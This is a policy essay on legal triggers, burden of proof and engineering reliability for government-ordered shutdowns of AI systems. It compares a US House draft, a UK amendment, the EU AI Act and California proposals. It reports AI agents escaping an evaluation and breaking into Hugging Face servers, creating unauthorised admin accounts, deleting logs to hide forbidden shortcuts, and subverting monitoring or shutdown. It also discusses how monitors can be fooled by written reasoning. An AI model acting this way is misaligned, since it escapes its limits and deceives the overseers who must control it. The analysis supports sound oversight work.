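The loss-of-control scenario is the broadest category. It covers any case in which a covered technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The draft gives four examples:

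- disobeying the developer or operator in a setting that involves critical infrastructure or is otherwise high-stakes
- changing operating rules or safety restrictions without authorisation
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- gaining unauthorised access to its own weights

The word "including" introduces these examples, so the list is not exhaustive. Read literally, the definition would cover a customer-service agent that closes complaints unread to improve its statistics, because its operator wanted it to solve them. Presumably no Secretary would shut down a major model over that, and the draft requires any order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. But if so many malfunctions qualify, the main limit on the Secretary is the judgment of what is proportionate, not the definition.

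Most of the examples are easier to apply than the general definition. Investigators can use access records, for instance, to determine whether a model obtained its own weights. The drafters could keep only the examples, but the definition would then not cover dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought of yet.

### The exclusion for testing

None of these events counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it or provoking it into misbehaviour. The exclusion makes sense because developers run such tests to find dangerous behaviour before customers do, and they would have a reason to look less hard if everything they found counted as a covered incident.

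The exclusion for testing is a problem when a test affects people outside it. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so an escape arguably ends the exclusion. But the draft does not define "other structured testing" or require it to be controlled, so a company could argue that an agent which escaped during an evaluation was still part of it. One more sentence in the draft would settle this, for example one that ends the exclusion as soon as a system affects computers whose owners have not agreed to take part.

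The exclusion also prevents the Secretary from acting on test results alone. If a laboratory showed that a model on sale could reliably disable its own shutdown mechanism, there would be no covered incident until the model did so outside a test.

### "Has occurred" and "credible risk"

The draft uses two triggers. The Secretary may issue an emergency order after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Elsewhere, the draft describes graduated measures, from slowing a system to shutting it down, that would apply when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of such an incident.

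The second passage requires the Secretary to consider, when writing the rules, whether companies must have the technical means to take such steps. It does not let the Secretary act on a forecast. A company might therefore need to be able to slow its model when a risk appears, but the government could not issue an emergency order to do so until something had happened. The draft also refers to accounts that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk, but it requires only that the company be able to suspend them.

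The choice of tense looks deliberate, because a passage on enforcement in the same draft lets the Secretary refer a case to the Attorney General if a violation of the law "has occurred, is occurring, or is about to occur". A court that compared the two passages would probably conclude that the emergency power does not cover incidents that are only about to happen.

The sponsors have described the power more loosely. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents it as authority to order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", whereas the draft requires more than the ability to cause harm.

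Although the draft requires a past incident, the Secretary can sometimes act before anyone is hurt, because three of the four kinds of incident can occur without injury. If a model hides an action, for example, the Secretary can act to prevent something worse. The draft is weakest where a model has dangerous abilities but has not yet misbehaved outside a test. It would not cover a model that would help an amateur make a pathogen until someone used it to do so and people died.

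The requirement is also too loose because the Secretary does not have to find that the danger continues. A covered incident that ended a month ago still "has occurred", so only the rule on proportionality could prevent an order. The judges in the stun-belt cases, by contrast, used past conduct as evidence of what the defendant might do during the trial. A better criterion would require both a past or present event and a reason to expect further harm.

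Officials also have to find out about the incident. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency power. California's current law also allows 15 days for critical safety incidents. The state's new recommendations would cut that to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Al Bayan.

### The British amendment

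The British proposal would allow a shutdown based on a forecast. Alex Sobel (2026), a Labour MP with 11 cross-party co-sponsors, proposed adding clause NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. The clause would let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State the power to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one.

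The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. Someone or something has compromised the security or operation of one or more relevant network and information systems.
2. The use or operation of an AI system in a data centre caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the system acted autonomously.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one with a "reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to severe, large-scale harm to human life, large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, or a significant weakening of national security, defence or intelligence.

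This test combines an event that has already happened with a judgment about what may follow. Officials can observe the compromise and do not have to wait for deaths. The test also does not depend on what the model intended, so it would treat a human attacker using an AI system and an agent acting alone in the same way. Its weakness is that "large-scale", "significant" and "reasonable likelihood" are not quantified, so two ministers could reach opposite conclusions about the same compromised hospital network.

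The clause could also permit a shutdown over a compliance offence. Data-centre operators would have to install equipment for carrying out shutdown orders and hold regular emergency exercises, and failing to do so would be an offence. The regulations could let officials close premises or turn off systems if they reasonably believed that somebody had committed this offence or might be about to. Read literally, the clause could allow officials to close a data centre because its operator planned to skip an exercise. The drafters probably had emergencies in mind, since the same list also includes "any other action necessary" to control the risk from one, but the clause does not clearly limit closures to emergencies.

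The House of Commons had not considered NC12 by early June 2026. It evidently did not become part of the bill, because members of the Lords were asking for a similar power in September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment to let the state intervene if a model malfunctions, arguing that the government lacked a clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown. The government rejected the idea later that month, although officials were still considering more targeted measures for the most significant risks.

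### The European and Californian powers

The European Commission has held a power of this kind since August 2, 2026, under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. The Commission can order a provider to limit the availability of a general-purpose model in the EU, take it off the market there or recall it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). General-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots, can perform many different tasks.

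Article 93 is closer to product-safety law than to an emergency power. It lets the Commission request measures from a provider "where necessary and appropriate" and fine a provider that does not comply. The Commission can make a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, but the article sets no such condition for the more severe step of withdrawing or recalling the model. This gives the Commission much flexibility, but a company cannot tell from the article which events would lead to its model being taken off the European market. The company cannot learn from past decisions either. The Next Web reports that nobody outside the Commission knows whether it has used the power, because its AI Office publishes nothing on the subject.

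Withdrawing a model from the EU market also differs from shutting it down, because withdrawal ends lawful supply there but the model may keep running in the United States and in the developer's own tests.

California has no shutdown power yet. Governor Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required the largest developers to build a kill switch. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend ways of requiring one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions AI agents that had worked, alone or together, to defeat companies' security protocols. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it after consulting Newsom's four-member expert panel and the Office of Emergency Services.

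The report recommends that officials be able to halt a model immediately on evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of loss of human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which summarises a report by Anadolu Agency. The order would lapse once the imminent danger had passed, whereas the House draft does not tie the power to a continuing danger.

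Accounts differ on whether the state would have to let the developer act first. CalMatters mentions only a developer's refusal to contain the system, Al Bayan also mentions inability, and UA.News mentions neither. If the state had to wait for a refusal, it could act only after the developer had been given the chance to, and it would need a deadline after which silence counts as refusal.

The proposal's meaning will depend on how legislators define "catastrophic". *California SB 53* (2025), the state's existing law on advanced models, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. If the new power used the same definition, its damage threshold would be ten times the House draft's. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7.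 Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

### Four test cases

The four sets of rules differ on which events permit a shutdown. The table shows how each set would probably apply, though no court or regulator has interpreted any of them in cases like these.

| Case | House draft | NC12 | Article 93 | California's proposal |
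|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Perhaps, if an escape ends the testing exclusion | No | Probably not | Perhaps, as a risk of loss of control |
| Hidden action, no damage | Yes | No | Possible | Only if it reveals a serious risk |
| Harm that builds over months | Yes, once the total reaches the threshold | Only with a compromised network | Possible | Not until catastrophe is imminent |
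| Weights that anyone can download | Only for covered companies, after an incident | Yes for copies in UK data centres, if all three parts are met | New supply, not existing copies | Hard to enforce on independent servers |

**The Hugging Face incident.** OpenAI is large enough to come under the House draft, and a model can be a covered technology even if the company uses it only internally. The main obstacle to a shutdown is the testing exclusion, because the agents were taking part in an evaluation. If Hugging Face's live servers were outside the test, the Secretary could cite the administrator accounts that the agents created without permission. The Secretary could not rely on the damage criterion, because nobody died and it would be difficult to value the damage at $100 million.

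Even then, the order would have come too late to prevent the break-in. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, so a 15-day reporting period would have run until August 4. California's proposed 48-hour period would have ended on July 22, a day after OpenAI disclosed its part. A government order might have been useful mainly for the saved version that OpenAI overlooked until July 29.

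NC12 would not have applied to the intrusion, because it covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. Article 93 has a similar limit. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says the model driving the intrusion was internal and never placed on the market, so it is unclear whether the company had to report the incident to the EU. Rules that apply only once a product is released are poorly suited to a model that is dangerous during development.

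Under the House draft, it is a covered incident if a coding agent takes a forbidden shortcut and then deletes the log entry that recorded it, even if the program works and nobody loses anything.

There is a serious argument for including concealment among the events that permit a shutdown. All the other criteria depend on monitoring, and a model that can deceive its monitor may be able to conceal its next action too, including a harmful one. Investigators also see only the attempts at concealment that fail. But a software fault can also delete a log entry, and a single missing entry is poor evidence of a plan. It would make sense for such an event to trigger an investigation or the suspension of that agent, and for a full shutdown to require more evidence. Repeated concealment after staff had corrected the agent would be more worrying, and reviewers could check for it.

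The House draft does not require the damage to come from a single event, so losses that build slowly could be added together. If a model used by many small businesses made accounting mistakes that cost them a total of $4 million a month, the losses would reach $100 million after 25 months. By then the government would have had two years to hold hearings and order corrections, so an emergency power would be the wrong tool.

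SB 53's definition would exclude these losses, however large, because they do not arise from a single incident. California's requirement of an imminent threat would have much the same effect. Article 93 fits the case better because it does not require an emergency. Slow harm may never look urgent enough for anyone to act. A regulator could reduce that risk by starting an ordinary investigation when total losses over, say, any 90 days exceed a set amount.

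Once a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model for anyone to download, it cannot withdraw the copies that other people have made. The House draft may not cover the developer, because offering a file for download is arguably different from offering a hosted service, and a company that gives its weights away may earn little from them. A small firm running a copy would also fall outside the draft because it earns little.

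NC12 does better in this case because it would let the Secretary of State order a British data centre to stop running a copy, regardless of who made the model. It would not reach copies on private computers or in other countries. According to Al Bayan, the Californian proposal would have developers draw up containment plans with cloud providers. Those plans would help only with copies on the providers' machines.

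For open-weight models, almost any criterion that depends on an incident would be met too late. The useful time to intervene is before the developer publishes the weights, when most of the available evidence is test results. The House draft's emergency power excludes that evidence.

### Objections and replies

Klaassen and Frazier complained that legislators had not made clear when a shutdown would be justified. That is only partly fair to the House draft, which names the official in charge, lists possible actions and defines the incidents. The complaint does apply to the loss-of-control scenario, which is worded so generally that it would cover minor faults. The bill also provides for partial measures and requires an order to be proportionate, which reduces the harm from a badly chosen trigger but doesn't tell a developer in advance what conduct will lead to an order.

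Rozenshtein complained that no coherent framework governed the June order to Anthropic. If a statute allowed a shutdown only after a listed incident, even an imperfect list would at least let a company argue that no such incident had taken place.

The British government objected to the whole idea. According to LBC, it said that a domestic block would not stop misuse elsewhere and that companies were responsible for making their products safe, and it pointed to the rest of its cyber-security bill.

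The argument about models abroad is strong where the danger comes from abroad. If an agent in an American data centre attacked a British hospital over the internet, shutting down data centres in Britain would not stop it. The argument is weaker if the agent runs in Britain, or if a British hospital has given a faulty model access to its own systems. NC12 covers data centres and the AI systems running in them, so it could help against the agent in Britain, and against the hospital's faulty model if that ran in a British data centre. A power can be worth having even if it does not work against every threat, provided officials do not rely on it for the ones it cannot stop.

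British officials would also have trouble gathering the evidence. LBC cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the UK's own testing institute and offered it only to vetted American organisations. A minister deciding whether such a model posed a catastrophic risk might depend on what the developer or another government chose to disclose. Clement-Jones may be right that the government lacks the legal power to order a shutdown, but it would also need enough information about the model to use that power well.

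## Who must prove the case for a shutdown, and how strongly

Officials with a list of triggers know which facts to look for, but they also need to know how sure they must be of those facts and whether a company can make them prove their case before they act. American courts have dealt with both questions for more than a century, in disputes over spoiled food, dangerous mines and disability payments.

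### When American officials may act before a hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government to take anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". In practice, the government must give an owner some kind of hearing before the loss becomes final. Officials and owners mostly argue about timing, because a hearing after the government has acted may come too late to help.

The general test comes from a lawsuit over disability benefits. A man named Eldridge had received them since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire and obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It then sent him a letter saying that he no longer seemed to be disabled, giving its reasons and inviting him to send more evidence. He replied that the agency already had enough, and the payments stopped that summer. Eldridge sued, arguing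 that the government owed him a full hearing before it stopped them.

Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, rejected the claim for the majority of the Supreme Court. He told courts to weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the government's action will affect
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the extra safeguard

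Eldridge had a real interest in keeping his benefits, but a smaller one than people on welfare, to whom the Court had granted a prior hearing in 1970 because they might have nothing else to live on. The decision about his benefits depended mainly on medical reports, which a claimant can answer in writing, and hearings for everyone would have been expensive. So before stopping his benefits, the agency needed current medical evidence and had to let him see and answer it. It did not have to prove that he had recovered, because the law required the worker to keep showing that he was disabled. After the benefits stopped, he could have a full hearing, go to court and collect back pay if he won.

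Back pay does not repair all the harm. The process took more than a year, and Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that a lender had foreclosed on Eldridge's home and that the family's furniture had been repossessed, leaving them to sleep in one bed.

The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes because, as with the stun belt's accident rate, they divided by different totals. Reviewers reversed 58.6 percent of the reconsidered decisions that claimants appealed, but only 3.3 percent of decisions overall. Powell gave neither figure much weight, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the agency's first decision was unreasonable at the time. Judging officials by the share of their shutdown orders that courts overturn will involve the same difficulty.

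Powell's test does not settle what should happen in an AI emergency, because all three factors may weigh heavily. The company could lose a great deal, the facts will probably be stranger and more disputed than those in a medical report, and the government may be trying to prevent deaths.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908) concerned a more urgent danger. In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors told a warehouse to hand over 47 barrels of poultry for destruction, saying the meat had gone bad. The company answered that the poultry was wholesome and would keep for three more months, leaving ample time for a hearing. When the company refused to hand it over, the inspectors closed the entire business.

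The Court held that the city could destroy unfit food without a hearing. Justice Peckham reasoned that somebody would have to guard the food until a hearing and might fail, and that legislators could decide whether the danger justified acting at once. The inspectors needed only their own finding that the food was unfit, and the city's ordinance did not say how sure they had to be. But their finding was not binding, so the owner could sue them afterwards, and they would lose unless they persuaded a jury that the food had been unfit. Peckham cited a Massachusetts case in which health officers had killed a horse they believed to be diseased. Such officers acted "at their peril" if the law offered the owner no compensation.

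The company's lawyer objected that the inspectors would destroy the owner's evidence along with the poultry. Peckham still thought the owner "amply protected". Evidence is easier to preserve when an AI system is stopped, provided the AI company keeps the model and its logs, as the House draft would require.

Peckham also remarked that closing the whole warehouse seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". The remark is sensible, although it did not decide the case, because the company's lawyer had chosen not to press the point. Evidence that 47 barrels were rotten did not show that the rest of the stock was. Likewise, evidence about one misbehaving agent does not justify stopping every model its developer runs, unless the others share the fault.

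Orders to stop mining are a closer comparison, since they interrupt a continuing business. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 let the Secretary of the Interior stop a dangerous mine immediately. A trial court initially found this unconstitutional because inspectors could halt work for 30 days without notice or a hearing, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus*. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the power in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association, Inc* (1981). The Court reasoned that public safety sometimes required swift action and that the law's criteria were objective and specific enough to restrain inspectors and reduce mistakes. Mine operators also got a prompt hearing afterwards and could then go to court.

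The trial court had cut the Secretary's deadline for answering requests for temporary relief from the statute's five days to 24 hours. The U.S. Supreme Court restored the five days because nobody had shown that the longer wait had hurt a mine operator or that a faster answer was feasible. The companies had challenged the law as a whole, so the justices did not have to decide whether an inspector had enough evidence for a particular order.

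Mining rules show what such evidence looks like. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Cessation orders* requires an inspector to stop an operation, "or the relevant portion thereof", on finding an imminent danger during an inspection. The West Virginia Code's *Cessation of operation by order of inspector* also covers imminent environmental harm that an inspector can reasonably expect. A separate federal law on mine safety, reproduced in GovInfo's *Mineral Lands and Mining*, requires the inspector to describe in detail the conditions that create the danger. Federal officials normally give a state ten days to deal with a reported violation before they inspect, but the surface-mining statute, as published by GovInfo, waives the wait if the informant supplies "adequate proof" of imminent danger and of the state's failure to act. The informant's tip prompts the inspection, and the inspector's own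 finding then supports the order to stop. AI regulators could similarly use a credible report to demand a company's logs, then use the logs to justify a shutdown.

A mining company argued that it had created no imminent danger because it had withdrawn its miners before the order arrived. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit (1974) disagreed. The test under the mine-safety law was whether the condition could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure a miner if normal work went on before anyone fixed it. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defeat a shutdown order just by saying it had already paused the model. That seems right, given the saved version that OpenAI overlooked in July.

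### What the AI proposals require officials to show

NC12, the amendment that Sobel proposed in the House of Commons, uses the phrase "reasonable grounds to believe". Under this standard, a minister's belief must rest on facts that would persuade a reasonable person, so a sincere hunch would not be enough. A minister who acted on good evidence but turned out to be wrong would still have acted lawfully.

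The standard is lower than it sounds, because the minister must believe there is a catastrophic risk, which itself means only a "reasonable likelihood" of large-scale harm. Suppose a minister is 60 percent sure that an AI system has compromised a hospital network, and thinks such a compromise would cause large-scale harm one time in five. The chance of that harm is then 12 percent. The minister might well satisfy the clause, which may be what its drafters wanted for a last-resort power.

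The draft from the US House of Representatives sets fewer requirements. It lets the Secretary of Homeland Security act on a determination that a covered incident has occurred, without stating how convincing the evidence must be, and it gives the company no chance to respond before the order. The Secretary can fine a company only after reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so a developer would have more protection against a $2 million fine than against an order that closes its main product. Urgency explains part of this difference, because an emergency may not leave time for a hearing before the order, but it does not explain why the draft never guarantees one after the emergency is over.

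A federal appeals court can still review a bare determination. American courts generally set aside decisions by officials that are arbitrary or ignore the evidence, so the Secretary would need some facts and a coherent explanation. Chicago's food inspectors had a heavier burden, because they had to prove to a jury from scratch that the poultry was bad. A court reviewing the Secretary's order would more likely ask whether the decision was reasonable given the information the Secretary had.

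Supporters of the bill could cite *Hodel*. The bill would give the Secretary five days to answer a company's request for reconsideration, and the law in *Hodel* also set a five-day limit. But under the bill, silence would count as a refusal, and the justices in *Hodel* relied on specific, objective criteria. On those grounds, an order would be fairly easy to defend if it were based on a logged shutdown command that an agent had deleted, but harder to defend if it were based on the loosely defined "loss-of-control scenario."

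An official who has to prove the case for a shutdown needs access to the evidence, most of which belongs to the developer. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI did not supply its logs of the July incident when members of Congress asked for them. The House draft would let the Secretary subpoena documents, but that takes time. If the official bore the whole burden of proof, a company could protect itself by withholding records. Judge Tjoflat held the government's silence against it in the Durham case, and an official could likewise treat missing logs as a reason to keep a system stopped until the company produced them.

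### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the rule applies when monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary and pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause unless they "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

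After half an hour the responders may know that the alarm is real, know that it is false, or still be unsure. Any sensible rule gives the same answer in the clear cases. The burden of proof matters only when they are unsure. Suppose that a company has 20 severe alarms in a year, and that within the time limit its staff confirm two and prove eight to be false. If those who want to stop must prove the danger, there will be two pauses. Under OpenAI's rule there will be 12. (These figures are invented.)

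The rule might have changed the June 27 decision if that day's alert had counted as severe. Staff knew the alert came from an evaluation, but that did not make it a false alarm.

A pause can still come late. OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects the activity, so an hour may pass before anyone has to stop anything. The company has not said who checks that its teams comply. The monitoring is mandatory for training runs and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools (outside programs and services). Since August 7 it has also covered all tool use by Astra, a more powerful model. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly a fifth as much as the activity it monitors.

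Responders also need reliable grounds for dismissing an alarm. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its actual goals. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it. Even so, harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence that an alarm is false, because the model under suspicion wrote it. Records of the commands it ran and the machines it contacted would be better evidence.

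OpenAI uses a lower standard for stopping a single conversation. Its guide for software developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that the system can stop a conversation over a "potential issue" and that a flag does not prove that anyone did anything wrong. Ending one conversation on a suspicion is reasonable if the user can easily start another.

A government could adopt a version of the 30-minute rule, but it would have to specify what counts as a severe alarm. Inside OpenAI, a monitoring system raises the alarm and the company bears the cost of responding. If an official could shift the burden of proof by declaring an alarm, the developer would have to disprove an unsupported claim, perhaps about something that never happened. The official should first have to produce specific evidence, such as a record of an intrusion. The developer would then have a short time to explain it or pause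 the system.

### How probable the danger has to be

A simple calculation shows how sure a decision-maker should be before stopping a system. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a false stop, and M the cost of failing to stop a real danger. Stopping is a mistake only if there is no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × F. Continuing is a mistake only if the danger is real, so its expected cost is *p* × M. Stopping has the lower expected cost when

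*p* × M > (1 − *p*) × F

Adding *p* × F to both sides gives *p* × (F + M) > F, and therefore

*p* > F / (F + M)

If failing to make a needed stop would do 99 times as much harm as a false stop, the threshold for stopping is a 1 percent probability that the stop is needed. At that probability, stopping and not stopping do equal harm on average. Out of 100 stops, 99 would be false and would do 99F of harm in total, where F is the harm from one false stop, and the other would prevent 99F of harm.

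| Cost of failing to stop, compared with a false stop | Stop if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 91% |
| The same | 50% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 999 times | 0.1% |

Familiar legal standards fit this pattern. "More likely than not" makes sense when both possible mistakes are roughly equally bad, as in a debt dispute between two companies. A criminal court that thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one should be at least 91 percent sure of guilt before convicting. OpenAI has not put a number on "conclusively", but if it means 99 percent sure that the alarm is false, the company is acting as though M were 99 times F.

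Even a justified stop disrupts hospitals and banks, so M should be the harm that the stop prevents minus the disruption it causes. M also depends on whether the stop works. If the order arrives so late that it prevents only half the loss in the 99-to-1 case, the threshold rises to about 2 percent.

Nobody knows M or F very precisely, and errors in estimating them do not cancel out. Suppose an official thinks M is equally likely to be 9 times F or 999 times F. The average is 504, which gives a threshold of about 0.2 percent, much closer to the 0.1 percent for the worse case than to the 10 percent for the milder one. Someone who can imagine a big enough catastrophe could therefore justify a shutdown on almost no evidence. Few people can reliably tell a probability of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent. This is a good reason to insist on at least one established fact about the particular system,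 however frightening the possible outcome, much as California's courts insist on manifest need.

The formula also adds up costs that fall on different people. Suppose a false stop costs the developer $1 million and its customers $4 million, while a missed danger costs the developer $20 million and everybody else $475 million. If all the losses are counted, the threshold is 5/500, or 1 percent. A developer that counts only its own losses will wait until the probability reaches 1/21, or nearly 5 percent. Officials may set the threshold too low, because voters are likely to blame them more for a disaster than for an outage. Even a correct total does not settle whether it is fair to interrupt a hospital's service to protect a bank on another continent.

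Repeated use also changes the result. The tenth false stop in a year may do more harm than the first, because customers start to leave and staff begin to dismiss alarms out of habit. But the small risks of letting runs continue also accumulate. If a company lets 100 runs continue, each with an independent 0.9 percent chance of real danger, every decision is correct under a 1 percent threshold, yet there is about a 60 percent chance that at least one run is dangerous. That may be acceptable if the company can pay for the damage, but not if a single failure would be irreversible.

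The calculation also assumes that people can only stop the system or let it carry on. In practice, they can take a smaller step or spend a few minutes finding out more. OpenAI's half-hour limits how long its staff may keep investigating while the activity continues.

### From the stun belt to the shutdown order

The stun-belt cases suggest that officials should need evidence before they shut down an AI system remotely. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

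1. Before a defendant wears a stun belt, courts require facts about that person's conduct and, in the federal case of Durham, evidence about the device and its operator.
2. They do so because a remote-controlled device can do serious harm by mistake, and an official's confidence is poor evidence that it will not.
3. A remote shutdown can also do serious harm by mistake, to people who depend on the system.
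4. When the same reason for demanding proof applies, officials should have to produce the same kind of proof, unless some other difference outweighs it.
5. Therefore, whoever orders a shutdown should produce facts about that particular system, and whoever installs the mechanism should produce evidence about its reliability and its operators.

The account of what courts require is accurate enough, although appeal courts have sometimes let a verdict stand when a judge ignored the rule. The weak point is the account of the courts' reasons, which leaves out most of them. Judges also worried about the defendant's testimony and the jury's impression of him, neither of which applies to software. Whether the claim about harm holds depends on the system. Stopping a model that writes advertisements does little damage, but stopping one that a hospital uses to check prescriptions might injure patients.

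A developer that receives a shutdown order is in much the same position as the warehouse or the mine, a business that officials stop because they think it endangers the public. Those cases also required specific facts, but they allowed officials to act first and prove those facts afterwards. They are a better guide than the stun-belt cases to timing and to the strength of proof. Only the stun-belt cases, however, require evidence about the mechanism and its operators, because neither seizing a barrel nor closing a mine depends on a transmitter that might fail or go off by accident.

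Software has no right to a fair trial, so some of the strictest requirements do not apply. For example, nobody should have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a shutdown did no harm, as the government had to do for Durham's belt. But the case for requiring evidence does not depend on software having rights. Eldridge's claim was about money, and the Chicago case was about frozen poultry. The developer has property at stake, and its customers may have more to lose than it does. Under the House draft, only the company can appeal. A hospital that uses the model would receive just a notice, and only "to the extent practicable". Because the hospital cannot contest the order, it has even more reason to want the Secretary to be held to a high standard of evidence.

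Another objection, that false stops need little proof because many can be undone, is sound for short pauses but gets weaker as the pause goes on. After OpenAI paused its large training run, it restarted the run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*, and the main loss was presumably time. But a stop can have permanent effects even if the system comes back unharmed, as when Eldridge lost his house. A reasonable rule would therefore require more proof as time passes. An unexplained severe alarm might justify a pause of an hour, and reasonable grounds a pause of a few days. A longer pause might require proof on the balance of probabilities, after a hearing.

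Compensation would help when a stop cannot be undone. Chicago's inspectors were allowed to destroy the poultry partly because the owner could make them pay for a mistake. Under NC12, officials could use enforcement powers such as closing premises, and the High Court could then order compensation. The House draft doesn't provide for compensation.

The most serious objection to requiring proof is that it causes delay, and people may die as a result. This is a strong reason not to require a hearing before every shutdown, and *Hodel* shows that American law does not require one. It is a much weaker reason to require no evidence at all, because an official who has a reason to act already has some evidence and can write it down in a few minutes. Some emergencies also leave time to examine the evidence. Two weeks passed between OpenAI's alert on June 27 and the start of the break-in at Hugging Face,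 so an hour's review would have done no harm.

Some incidents will be faster than that. Legislators and companies can decide in advance which facts justify an immediate stop in those cases, and who bears the burden if the facts remain unclear, so that staff do not have to debate the standard of proof during an attack. The official would still have to justify the order afterwards, as the inspectors in Chicago did, but would have more time and probably better access to the logs.

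## How to show that the mechanism works when called on and stays idle otherwise

Evidence that a system is dangerous is of little use if the system keeps running after the order to stop. Engineers who design emergency valves and brakes have long estimated how often these devices fail, mostly with simple arithmetic. Some of that arithmetic works for a remote shutdown mechanism, but several of its assumptions do not hold for software and AI agents.

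### How likely the stop is to fail

An emergency device is idle nearly all the time, so a fault can go unnoticed for months. A valve that has rusted open, for example, looks like a working one until somebody tries to close it. The probability of failure on demand is the average chance, over the device's time in service, that it will not work when needed.

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety equipment, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The risk engineer Olivier Iddir describes them as order-of-magnitude bands, so each is ten times as strict as the one below. The figures in the table apply to devices needed no more than about once a year, which the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs calls low demand.

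| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Fewer than 1 in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Fewer than 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers choose a safety integrity level (SIL) by dividing the tolerable accident rate by the rate of emergencies, a method set out in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is*. If a developer expects one emergency a year and can accept one failed stop in 400 years, its shutdown mechanism needs a probability of failure on demand of 1/400, or 0.0025, which falls within SIL 2.

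For a single device, the probability depends on how often hidden faults arise (λ) and how long the owner waits between proof tests (T), which are periodic tests meant to reveal those faults:

probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

The formula divides by two because a fault that arises at a random time goes undiscovered for half the test interval on average. If a device develops one hidden fault per million hours, the probability that it fails when called on is about 0.0044 with yearly tests (every 8,760 hours) and about 0.0011 with quarterly tests. The developer in the example would miss its target with yearly tests but meet it with quarterly ones, using the same equipment.

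This assumes that the test finds every fault. The 61508 Association's workshop *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) also covers imperfect tests. If the yearly test finds only 90 percent of faults, and the rest remain until the owner replaces the device after ten years, the probability rises from 0.0044 to about 0.0083. A test is likely to miss faults if it only turns a console light green and nobody checks that a machine has stopped.

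The command path of an AI shutdown mechanism probably breaks far more often than a valve. An engineer may change a firewall rule that the stop command depends on, or a security certificate may expire. If such a fault occurs about once a year and nobody notices until the next test, a mechanism that staff test yearly will be broken about 37 percent of the time. (The simple formula is too crude for such frequent faults.) Monthly tests reduce this to about 4 percent, and daily tests to about 0.14 percent. A company can test a command path every day at little cost, whereas a chemical plant may have to interrupt production to test a valve.

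### What a second channel adds

A company can also install a second stopping channel, so that either one can stop the system. If both channels have the fault rate in the first example, are tested yearly and fail independently, the probability that neither works is (λT)²/3, or about 0.000026. That is about 1/170 of the probability that a single channel fails.

Suppose that 5 percent of faults disable both channels at once, perhaps because both depend on the same login service. The probability of failure becomes about 0.00024, only 18 times lower than with one channel. Shared faults account for about nine-tenths of the remaining risk, so the company would gain little by making either channel more reliable. Giving the channels separate credentials, networks and power supplies would help more.

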